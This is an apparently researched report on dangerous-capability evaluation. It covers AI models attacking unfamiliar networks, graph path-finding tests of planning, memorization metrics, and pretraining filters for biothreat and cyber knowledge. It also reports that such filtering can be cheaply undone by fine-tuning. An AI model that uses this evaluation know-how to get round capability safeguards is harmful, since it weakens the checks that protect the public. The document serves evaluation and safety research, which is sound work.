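Since nobody had designed a solution to Zero Energy, there was none in the training data to recall. The result is strong evidence that the two Astra models can plan an attack on an unfamiliar network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Twelve successes in a row put the success rate on this network above about 78% with 95% confidence, but they cover only one network. An evaluator would learn more from a second network, built by different people, than from another twelve attempts on the first.

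The security company Irregular tested more varied situations in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success on complete attack scenarios, which require planning and recovery from failed steps, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra succeeded 39% of the time at the Hard level, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any at Elite, the highest level.

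## Testing path-finding on graphs the model has never seen

Building a network like Zero Energy takes skilled people, and even they can't say exactly how much of an attack on it would be familiar to a model. An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving up realism. A short program can generate thousands of maps like the one with six towns, work out the correct routes, and replace the town names with random numbers so that the maps match nothing in the training data. Each map is called a graph, the towns are called nodes, and the roads are called edges.

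Researchers use two designs. In one, they write a new graph into every prompt as a list of edges and ask for a route between two nodes. If the model finds such routes more often than guessing would, it must be getting them from the list. In the other, researchers train a network on a single graph until it has memorized every edge, but keep some routes out of the training data. They then ask for those routes, naming the start, the goal, or both. Success shows that the network can join memorized edges into routes that were not in its training data.

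| | New graph in each prompt | One graph learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Where the edges are | In the prompt | In the model's weights |
| What is new at test time | The whole graph | Only the route |
| What success shows | The model can plan from what it is given | The model can combine facts it remembers |
| Who can run the test | Anyone who can send prompts | Someone who can train or fine-tune the model |

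### Building a path-star graph

Many random graphs can be solved without planning ahead, because the goal may be one step from the start or every wrong turn may be a short dead end. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, removed such clues by using the path-star graph, in which several branches of equal length leave one centre and the goal is at the end of one of them.

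To build one by hand, take node 14 as the centre and draw three branches with three further nodes on each:

- 14 → 3 → 22 → 9
- 14 → 31 → 5 → 18
- 14 → 27 → 11 → 40

Then break the branches into nine edges and shuffle them: 5→18, 14→27, 22→9, 31→5, 11→40, 14→3, 3→22, 14→31, 27→11. The prompt contains this list, the start (14) and the goal (18). The answer is 14, 31, 5, 18.

Three edges leave node 14, and nothing about them shows which one to take. The model has to follow all three branches to their ends, or trace back from 18 to 5 to 31. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has only one way out. With labels from 0 to 99, there are about 10¹⁹ ways to number even this small graph, so a model is very unlikely to have seen it in training.

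### How correct prefixes teach a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 path-star graphs each. The networks included the pre-trained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They learned to solve the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a branch at random, which is correct 50% of the time with two branches and 20% with five.

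The cause is the usual training method for language models, in which the network learns to predict each token from the prompt and the correct answer up to that point. When it has to predict 5 in the example above, it has already seen 14 and 31, so it only needs to find the edge that starts with 31 and copy the other end, and it can ignore the goal. Networks learn this shortcut quickly, and from then on they learn nothing about looking ahead from the later steps.

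Only the first step still requires lookahead, and that step is very hard to learn on its own. If the network could try ten operations at each stage of tracing back, a three-stage procedure would be one of 1,000 combinations, and a seven-stage procedure would be one of 10 million. A procedure with a single wrong stage scores no better than a guess, so the score doesn't show when the network is close.

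To check this explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained networks a random first node, often on a wrong branch. On most graphs, the networks followed that branch to its end almost every time. The researchers also trained networks to write the route backwards, from 18 to 14. Each step then has only one option, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. So the architecture can represent the solution, but the networks did not learn it from ordinary training on forward routes.

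The shortcut can also inflate scores when an evaluator grades each step as if the earlier ones were correct. On the three-branch graph, a model that guesses the first step would average a third of the marks for that step and get full marks for the other two, or 78% overall. Any test that returns an agent to the correct path after each mistake can overstate its planning ability in the same way, because the evaluator makes the difficult choice for it.

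### Training on more than the next token

In multi-token prediction, the network learns to predict several upcoming tokens from the same point. At node 14, it has to predict both 31 and 5 before 31 is in its input, so it cannot get 5 by copying from the edge that starts with 31.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token training on star graphs with two branches. Networks trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had, while those trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% with half a million examples. At test time, all the networks generated one token at a time.

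Blocking the shortcut explains only part of the gain. The researchers also used binary trees, where the route forks at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training began to work on these trees as the data and the networks grew, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. The researchers also proved that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer network on a very small star graph to find the goal first and then look for the edge that leads there.

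The failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found is specific to one training method. But DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, was trained with a form of multi-token prediction, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a current commercial model shares the failure.

### How far models look ahead without writing

A model can trace a route in its written reasoning, or it can plan inside the network without writing out intermediate steps, which is called latent planning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how deep latent planning goes. They asked for only the first node on the correct branch, which is 31 in the example, so there were no later steps to copy. They also trained each model on graphs of a single depth, where depth is the number of nodes on each branch after the centre, so a model could not learn a short version of the procedure and then extend it. They started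 at depth three because at depth two the answer is the node next to the goal.

Guessing works better with fewer branches, so Xu and colleagues correct for chance. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. With five branches, a guesser is right 20% of the time, so a model with 36% accuracy has a skill of (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.2.

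| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

A model gets credit for a depth if it beats guessing with at least one of five branch counts, by a margin that a guesser would reach less than once in 100,000 tests. The model doesn't have to plan well to pass, but the evidence that it beats guessing must be strong. The GPT models answered only 100 questions per type of graph, so with two branches a model needed about 72 correct answers. The test could therefore have missed weak planning at greater depths.

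Depth limits the models more than graph size does. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on 51-node graphs with ten branches of depth five, but did no better than chance on 13-node graphs with two branches of depth six. GPT-5.4's performance declined more gradually with depth. With examples in the prompt, its skill was close to 1 at depth four, between 0.70 and 0.92 at depth five, and between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth six. Nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-5.4, so seven is a lower limit on the depth it could learn to handle.

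Models could apply a procedure at depths where they could not learn it. Those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above guessing, while some trained on five steps still beat chance at eight. Xu and colleagues give eight as the limit in their summary, but they also report that GPT-4o went four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on deeper graphs than it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes further along the correct branch. It had found the right branch but stopped tracing too early, rather than guessing.

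Models taught to write out the backward trace solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates.

### Why mixed depths give a different answer

Xu and colleagues contrast their result with *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), in which Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on shallow and deep problems together. Those networks looked ahead at least 15 steps almost perfectly without writing any of the steps out.

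The two results are compatible. A network trained on easy graphs as well as hard ones can learn a short trace first, then repeat the same operation once more for each extra step. If it is trained only on deep graphs, it gets no reward until the whole procedure works. So transformers can do deep latent planning, but they have trouble learning it from final answers at a single depth.

It is less clear which experiment resembles the training of a commercial model. Commercial models are trained on problems of many depths, as Saparov and colleagues' networks were, yet GPT-5.4 got no further than a depth of seven, possibly because training on ordinary text rarely rewards looking many steps ahead without writing them down. A developer could add problems of gradually increasing depth, deliberately or as part of general reasoning training, so evaluators shouldn't assume that another model has the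 same limit.

It may already be out of date. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can do without a written chain of thought. If correct, the result would mean this ability is now growing significantly faster than before. The figure is a rough guess because too few of the available tasks are long enough.

### Joining edges learned in training

When the graph is stored in the model's weights, the evaluator must decide how far a test route should be from the routes in the training data. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) generated graphs with 100 nodes. They trained on every edge and on full routes for 10% of the connected pairs of nodes, then tested on the remaining pairs, which they sorted into four grades.

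| Grade | What the training data contained | Accuracy with next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A route to the same goal that passed through the start | 93% |
| 1 | Such a route through a node one edge from the start | 87% |
| 2 | Such a route through a node two edges from the start | 64% |
| 3 | Nothing that close | 31% |

The network can answer grade 0 pairs by repeating the end of a training route, but at grade 3 it has to join several pieces of training routes. Overall accuracy was 89% because most test pairs were in the easy grades, so an evaluator who reported only that number would miss the failure on routes that need the most joining. Predicting two tokens ahead raised grade 3 accuracy to 36% in its simplest form and to about 45% in the best modified versions. With the most training data, the modified versions also raised accuracy on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about moving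 stacked blocks, from 78% to as much as 86%.

These results suggest that joining remembered edges is difficult but possible. A later experiment found much greater success and a surprising explanation for it.

### A memory that works like a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks on a single huge path-star graph. In some training examples, the network received a node and had to output one of its neighbors. Training on these continued until it had memorized every edge. In other examples, it received the last node of a branch and had to output the route to it from the centre. The researchers used 75% of the branches for route training and tested the network on the rest, whose edges it had seen only one at a time.

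The networks chose the correct first node on these unseen routes with up to 100% accuracy in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. They succeeded with branches of six to ten steps, even when the researchers trained them on only the first step of each route. Networks fail at this same choice when a much smaller graph is in the prompt.

If a network stored edges as a simple list of pairs, it would have to look up the node before the goal, then the node before that, and so on. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. Each node u has a vector Φ(u), a list of numbers that identifies it but says nothing about its neighbors, and a separate matrix W records which nodes connect:

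score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high only if u and v share an edge, so a ten-step route requires ten lookups. In what the researchers call geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the connections:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Nodes that are near each other in the graph get similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. Suppose the first nodes of the three branches above, 3, 31 and 27, have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the goal, 18, has (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Their scores against the goal are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so the network picks 31. This takes one comparison per branch, however long the branch is.

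The researchers found this pattern in the trained networks. The vector for the end of a branch was closer to the vector for that branch's first node than to those for the first nodes of other branches. The pattern appeared even in networks trained only on edges and never asked for a route. Networks with frozen vectors failed at path-finding. It remains unclear why the networks didn't store the graph as a simple lookup, which they could have done and which is quicker to learn. On very small graphs, lookup formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100.

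Success of this kind is neither recall nor planning in the usual sense. The route was not in the training data, so the network can't have memorized it. But the prompt doesn't include the graph needed to work the route out, and at test time the network does little more than compare the positions of vectors. Most of the computation happened earlier, when training on the separate edges set those positions.

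As with the six towns, an evaluator can still separate this ability from planning by changing the map. If they state in the prompt that two branches have swapped ends, the stored positions will lead the model the wrong way.

The finding also bears on removing dangerous material from training data. A developer might delete every document that contains a complete hazardous procedure and leave those that contain single pieces. If geometric memory works in ordinary language as it does on these graphs, a model might connect the pieces anyway. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that such memory could help models connect scattered information, but their evidence comes only from symbolic tasks, and results on reasoning without written steps in natural language have been mixed. Geometric memory is also approximate and may produce connections that don't exist, which would make it less useful for procedures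 where every step has to be right.

### Results with written reasoning

Models are much better at path-finding when they can reason in writing, which dangerous-capability evaluations usually allow. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld. A Blocksworld puzzle can be drawn as a path-star graph, with the table as the centre and each tower as a branch. To reach a block, the model has to find the block's tower in a shuffled list of facts and remove every block above it.

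In the main puzzles, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions. Removing a block takes two actions, and so does placing one on the new tower, so the shortest plan has

2 × (number of blocks in the way) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. In one example, seven blocks cover the first goal block and three cover the second, which gives 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22.

The researchers also wrote a disguised version that describes a graph, four rules for detaching and attaching nodes, and a target pattern, without mentioning blocks or towers. Like Corrêa and colleagues' scrambled tasks, it keeps the same logic but removes the familiar wording.

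In a set of puzzles with 4 to 220 goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some puzzles with more than 100. On the disguised version, it failed occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and consistently above 150. In another set, where the number and height of the towers also grew, its mistakes began at smaller sizes on the disguised version, but it also solved some larger puzzles than it did in the original wording. These results are good evidence that it worked from the edges in the prompt.

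On the set with up to 220 goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro produced a valid plan for about 58% of the ordinary puzzles and a shortest plan for 21%. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the model could no longer treat the towers separately, the success rate stayed about the same but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. Their description of the plans as following the theoretical optimum almost perfectly is therefore too generous. The model can trace long chains but is worse at handling subproblems that affect one another.

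It also did better than two general planning programs, one of which solved none of the puzzles within a 60-second limit. The puzzles are easier than that comparison suggests, because a programmer who noticed the structure could solve the main ones with a few lines of code.

Successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for the plan with 22 actions. Bohnet and colleagues take this steady rate as a sign that the model simulates the plan step by step. The rate is consistent with that explanation, but reciting a memorized plan would also use more tokens for longer plans. The better argument against recitation is that the puzzles were newly generated.

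In July 2026, Huang and colleagues identified two planning abilities in small open models, judging single steps and seeing what is reachable. These abilities help explain why results differ so much between tests. To test the second ability directly, the researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of the facts that could become true, and its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When they asked the model to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the puzzle wrongly.

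The format of the question made an even larger difference. On the hardest type of question, about which actions could ever become possible, models averaged 63% when they answered yes or no and 3% when they had to produce the answer. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so 63% is only about 26% of the way from chance to a perfect score, but the gap between formats is still large. An attacker has to find a route, whereas a path-finding test that offers four routes to choose from mostly measures the ability to check them.

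GraphWalks, a public test from OpenAI, avoids this problem by asking for nodes instead of offering choices. The model gets a long list of edges and, depending on the question, has to return either the nodes that a breadth-first search finds (a search that looks one edge away, then two, and so on) or all the nodes with an edge into a given node (*TrajLong*, 2026). According to *Trace as State* (2026), the difficulty depends partly on the depth of the search and the number of such incoming edges, but also on how many nodes the search has to track at once.

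In May 2026, GPT-5.2 scored highest on breadth-first search in prompts under 128,000 tokens, at 94.0%, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k*. On longer prompts, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* put Claude Mythos Preview first with 80.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the best models can do now. They also measure only part of planning, because the question tells the model how to search and doesn't require it to choose between routes. A low score on a very long prompt may mean that the model lost track of edges in the list, even if it could trace a shorter one correctly.

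### A checklist for building the test

An evaluator who can only send prompts should use new graphs. The following steps deal with the problems that the experiments above ran into.

1. **Generate a new graph for each question.** Number the nodes at random, shuffle the edges and keep the questions private. If anyone will fine-tune the model first, remove every training graph that matches a test graph.
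2. **Remove local clues.** Make the branches equally long and at least three steps deep. Check that simple rules, such as choosing the edge listed first, score no better than chance.
3. **Use several shapes.** A path-star graph has only one real decision. Add trees that fork at every step, and graphs in which an early choice closes off a later one.
4. **Vary depth, branches and length separately.** To test depth alone, add unrelated edges to the shallow graphs until all the prompts are equally long.
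5. **Ask for the whole route.** Have a program check that every edge is in the prompt and that the route ends at the goal. Score the first decision separately, and don't correct the model partway.
6. **Run each graph in three ways.** Try it with written reasoning off, with it on, and with tools. A model that can run code may write a search program, which is a useful ability but a different one.
7. **Change the correct route.** In the example above, replace 5→18 and 22→9 with 5→9 and 22→18. The way to 18 now leads through 3, although the list looks almost the same.
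8. **Report skill and uncertainty at each depth.** With five branches and 100 questions, a guesser's accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so 36% is clearly above chance and 24% is not.
9. **Keep the wrong answers.** A node on the correct branch suggests an unfinished trace. An edge that isn't in the prompt suggests a reading error or, in a model that has learned another graph, the Path Reuse that Dai and colleagues observed.

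A developer with fine-tuning access could add a fixed-graph test by training the model on an invented network and asking it for routes that were not in the fine-tuning data. The developer should report separate scores for routes close to the training data and routes far from it, as in Zhong and colleagues' four grades.

### What a graph score says about a real threshold

A path-finding score matters very little for a threshold like CB-1, which a model can meet through accurate recall. For CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, the score measures one ability that the threshold requires. A model that can find long routes through new graphs can keep track of dependencies it hasn't seen before, so an evaluator can't argue that all its successes must come from recall.

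A model that passes this test may still be unable to carry out an attack or a weapons project. The prompt lists every edge, while an attacker has to discover the network by acting in it. Laboratory steps, unlike edges in the graph, may work only some of the time and fail without any visible sign. The graph also leaves out the expert knowledge needed to identify the possible steps. An evaluator can make the test slightly more realistic by showing only the edges that leave the current node and making some of them fail. The model then has to explore, remember dead ends and change its plan, but it still needs no knowledge of computers or biology.

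Gains on simple graphs also don't always carry over to other tasks. In the experiments on multi-token prediction, training networks to predict two tokens ahead raised accuracy on star graphs from 50% to 100%. The same change left accuracy at 60% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and raised it from 10% to 28% on a logic puzzle. These were small networks trained separately on each task, so the result is weak evidence about how abilities are related in a frontier model. An evaluator could test whether graph scores predict how far different models get in a cyber range. Until someone has shown that they do, a graph score shouldn't replace a realistic test.

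Failure is even harder to interpret. A model may fail because the list is long, the format is unfamiliar or it isn't allowed to reason in writing. Real tasks often contain clues that path-star graphs are designed to exclude, and a person misusing the model would let it write notes and run programs. If the model fails on graphs but successfully attacks unfamiliar networks, the evaluator should trust the attack results. Failure deserves more weight when it persists across several kinds of graph, even with written reasoning and tools, and the model also does poorly on altered versions of realistic tasks.

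The depth limit may be most useful for spotting recall. Suppose that, with written reasoning turned off, a model can look ahead only seven steps on new graphs, but in a published hacking exercise it immediately chooses an unusual first move whose purpose becomes clear only 15 steps later. The model is unlikely to have planned that move, so it may well have already known the exercise. Before concluding this, the evaluator should check that the move wouldn't look sensible to anyone who knows the field, for example by giving the model a new exercise in which the same move leads nowhere.

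## Measuring what changes when training examples are left out

The most direct way to find out whether a model already knew an exercise would be to retrain it without the exercise and see whether it still succeeds. Suppose a developer removes the puzzle book with the six-town map from the training data. If the new model still finds the route A–B–C–F and solves similar maps, it didn't need the book, but if it fails on that map, the old model was probably recalling the answer from the book.

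Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measure by adapting an earlier definition for classifiers. The counterfactual memorization of an example x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is that model's score on x. E is the average over many such models. The measure is the average score of models trained on the example minus the average score of models trained without it.

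Suppose one group of models trained on the published solution to a hacking exercise and another group did not. If the first group's success rate averages 0.90 and the second's averages 0.85, the difference is 0.05. The models do almost as well without the solution, which suggests general ability. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.10, the difference is 0.80, which suggests recall. But averages of 0.10 and 0.05 also differ by 0.05, even though both groups usually fail, so an evaluator should report both averages as well as the difference.

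### Four hundred models

Comparing two training runs that differ by one document would show very little, because random variation between runs hides such a small effect. Every document would also need its own pair of runs. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by training 400 small language models on each of three collections: news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Each collection had about 2.1 million documents, and each model trained on a random quarter of them. For any given document, about 100 models had seen it and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in a collection. The score compared the share of the document's tokens that each group predicted correctly. Scores from separate groups of models put the documents in much the same order once each group had about 96 models.

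Text that looks unlike ordinary English, such as tables, lists, passages in capital letters and pages in several languages, scored highest. An old press release in capitals scored 0.65, for example. News reports of particular events often came next. Text from templates scored low. A notice about new stock options scored 0.04, and the website that published it uses the same wording for many companies, so a model could learn that wording from the other notices.

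Common phrases and facts score low for the same reason. So many documents mention that Paris is in France that leaving one out changes nothing. The researchers wanted this result because they were interested in private and rare information. An evaluator working on a threshold like CB-1 is interested in common facts too, since a widely published fact can help a novice as much as a rare one. A low score shows only that the model didn't depend on that one document, and the model may still remember the fact.

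The same 400 models also show how training on one document affects a model's performance on another text, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence. Evaluators often need this measure because the training data may contain a write-up of a test task but not the task itself. The strongest effects in their experiment were between nearly identical articles. Influence functions, which the next section covers, estimate such effects without retraining.

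The models had only about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 passes over their data. Memorization grew with each pass, and large models usually make far fewer passes, so the measured amounts are weak evidence of how much a frontier model memorizes.

### Cheaper substitutes

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that requires no retraining. They split a training text into a beginning p and an ending s, then compare how likely the ending is after its own beginning with how likely it is in general:

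ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

P(s), the probability of an ending regardless of what comes before it, is estimated by averaging the ending's probability after thousands of random beginnings from the training data. The ending's probability after its own beginning is then divided by P(s). If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000. An ending meets the definition of prior-aware memorization only if it is likely after its own beginning and the ratio is high. "John Doe" is a fairly likely ending for many sentences, so its ratio is low even if the model produces the name in exactly the right place.

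To check the ratio against the full measure, Tiwari and colleagues took 50 pairs of beginnings and endings from Wikipedia articles and, for each pair, trained a small model without it. The correlation was 0.71, but with only 50 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.83, so the ratio is useful for ranking texts but can't replace the full measure. They then applied the ratio to two families of older open models, LLaMA and OPT. In the largest models, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier tests would have classified as memorized were merely common. The share depends on the cutoff for the ratio, which the researchers set using endings that are easy to predict.

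This finding is a good reason not to treat every verbatim match as recall of a particular document. But a high ratio can't separate planning from recall, because a correct plan always depends closely on the situation in the prompt. On the path-star graph in the previous section, the route 14, 31, 5, 18 is likely after the graph's list of edges and almost impossible after random text, so the ratio would be enormous even if the model had worked the route out. The full measure can separate planning from recall, because a model that plans would solve the graph equally well without having trained on it.

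Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, keep the comparison between models but use only two. They split a dataset at random and train one model on each half in the same way. The model that trained on a given text is the target and the other is the reference. Their score averages the difference in log-probability over the tokens of interest:

TRA(x) = mean[log p_target(xₜ) − log p_reference(xₜ)]

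If the target gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.2, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. Patterns that can be learned from either half largely cancel out. The average score over many random splits equals counterfactual memorization measured in log-probability, but a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate.

In one experiment on whether models recall answers or work them out, researchers fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on invented job applications. The models had to predict a number calculated from six details in each application, without being told the rule. With the easiest rule, the models learned to calculate the number, and the versions that did best on validation data had memorized almost nothing. With harder rules, the models couldn't find the pattern and instead memorized which number went with each applicant's name and ID. A frontier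 model could find much harder rules, but it may also memorize answers when a task reaches the limit of its ability. Evaluators should therefore be most suspicious of a success on a public task when the model fails new tasks of the same type.

### Why a low score does not prove planning

Suppose the training data includes five websites that explain how to solve a hacking exercise. If the developer removes one, the model can still learn the solution from the other four. Its success rate might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, even though every success is recall.

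Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by fine-tuning 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of questions and answers. For 100 of the questions, they added versions of the answer with one token changed. Their memorization score was the amount by which training on a record reduced the model's loss on it. This score was 1.41 for unique records but only 0.50 for records with near-copies, even though the models reproduced the answers with near-copies about five times as well, according to a measure of overlap with the original text.

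Comparing the effects of different training documents can reveal undetected copies. Unique records had on average nine times as much effect as the next most influential record, while records with near-copies had only 1.3 times as much. If several documents have similar effects on a test task, the evaluator should remove them all at once before concluding that the model doesn't depend on them.

A model can retain a general procedure even when particular examples of it are left out of training. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that a model still completed exactly after researchers had filtered them out of its training data. One is a list of dates, which the model can continue by following the rules of the calendar. Another is a list of American presidents and their terms, which it can complete by recalling facts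 that appear in many other documents. The memorization score is low for both. When Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, their model exactly completed 74.4% of the test sequences, none of which it had seen verbatim.

If leaving one document out of training barely changes a model's performance, the model does not depend on that document, but it could still be recalling the solution from others. To rule that out, a developer has to remove everything that could have taught the model the solution, which for most dangerous capabilities means removing a whole subject.

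### Leaving out a subject

Researchers have already trained models with some examples left out on a small scale, mostly to find out whether this makes the models safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

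Other models could answer about a third of the questions from the options alone, so the researchers left those out. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34–37%, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models 24–27%, about chance. Scores on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by less than two points.

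The filtered model kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, but the other format suggests that much of what remained was skill at choosing between options. The multiple-choice results alone could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the role of general ability. This kind of comparison needs a test that a model can't pass by eliminating bad answers.

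In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on medicine because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities. They removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. These models predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, so an experiment on small models may understate how much a large one depends on the missing text.

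Models can learn some subjects more easily than others from related training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. Larger models were better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Without viral proteins in training, the gain from increasing model size was still 36% as large (confidence interval 13% to 60%), and the models must have learned this part from other proteins. Most of the loss from leaving out viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, while two other families showed almost none. Evaluators should report results for each subtopic, since an average can hide such a difference.

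### Supplying the documents in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had kept facts out of the filtered models' weights but had not removed their ability to find and use those facts in a text.

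For a threshold like CB-1, an evaluator should therefore test a filtered model both with and without documents, because a person misusing the model could paste them in, or an agent could find them online. O'Brien and colleagues say that a model probably adds little in such cases, because the person could use the same search tool. The protocol-writing experiment that CSIS describes suggests that a model can add more than this for non-experts.

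Supplying documents could be even more useful for a threshold like CB-2. If a filtered model gets background papers but no plan, and then produces a sound plan, it must have worked out much of the plan from those papers. These experiments did not test this, because their questions were easy for a non-expert with the abstract and required reading but very little planning. The other filtering experiments also scored single answers or predictions, not projects with many dependent steps.

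| Result after leaving out the subject | For a threshold that recall can meet | For a threshold that requires planning |
|---|---|---|
| The model still succeeds without documents | Removing the subject did not remove the danger | Strong evidence against recall, if the filter was thorough and the task has many dependent steps |
| It succeeds only with documents | People who can find the documents may still get serious help | Evidence of planning, if the documents contain no plan |
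| It fails even with documents | The original model may still meet the threshold through recall | Unclear, because the filter may have removed skills as well as solutions |

The result in the last row is hard to interpret because training on a subject teaches methods as well as facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of a model's training data with invented school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems than a model trained without them. It also improved slightly on problems with more steps than any it was trained on, whose solutions it couldn't have recalled. A large gap between models trained with and without a subject shows that the ability depends on the subject's documents, but not that the model recites them.

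The effects of leaving out training data are hardest to interpret in cybersecurity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because offensive and defensive skills are so closely tied. A model trained without anything about software flaws would probably also be a worse programmer, so its failure to attack a network would be weak evidence of how the original model succeeded. The same paper lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, which matters more for a planning threshold than how many facts a filter removes.

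### Checking that the knowledge is really gone

A filtered model is a useful comparison only if the knowledge is missing rather than suppressed. Fine-tuning can help distinguish the two, since a suppressed ability often returns after a little training. O'Brien and colleagues report that methods for suppressing knowledge after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Knowledge they had suppressed with circuit-breaking returned quickly even when they trained on unrelated Wikipedia articles. There is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because they did not recover it from those articles and remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers.

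Leaving out training examples and measuring what changes gives weaker evidence that filtering makes a published model safe. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. Restoring their own largest protein model cost at most about $80. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text during pre-training to make the subject harder to learn later, which is meant to raise this cost.

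### What it would cost on a frontier model

One frontier training run costs about $500 million, so the full measure is too expensive. If cost rises in proportion to the amount of data, training 400 models on a quarter of the data each would cost as much as 100 full runs, or $50 billion. Even 96 models would cost $12 billion. Training two models on half the data each would cost about $500 million in total, but they would be weaker than the model the developer wants to release and might memorize different things.

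Leaving out one subject takes one extra training run, which also costs about $500 million. The filtering itself adds little computation, less than 1% in *Deep Ignorance*. All the pre-training for that project cost $476,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of one frontier run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pre-training data are error-prone and slow to give results.

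A developer can make this comparison with less training compute. One that already filters hazardous text from its models has half of the comparison, the model trained without the text. It could estimate the other half by training a smaller pair of models, one with the text and one without. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines a subject to particular parameters, which the developer can then remove. One training run therefore yields models with and without the subject, though the models in the paper were also too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run by changing 1.8% of the data, and they found negligible interference between the experiments. Their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters.

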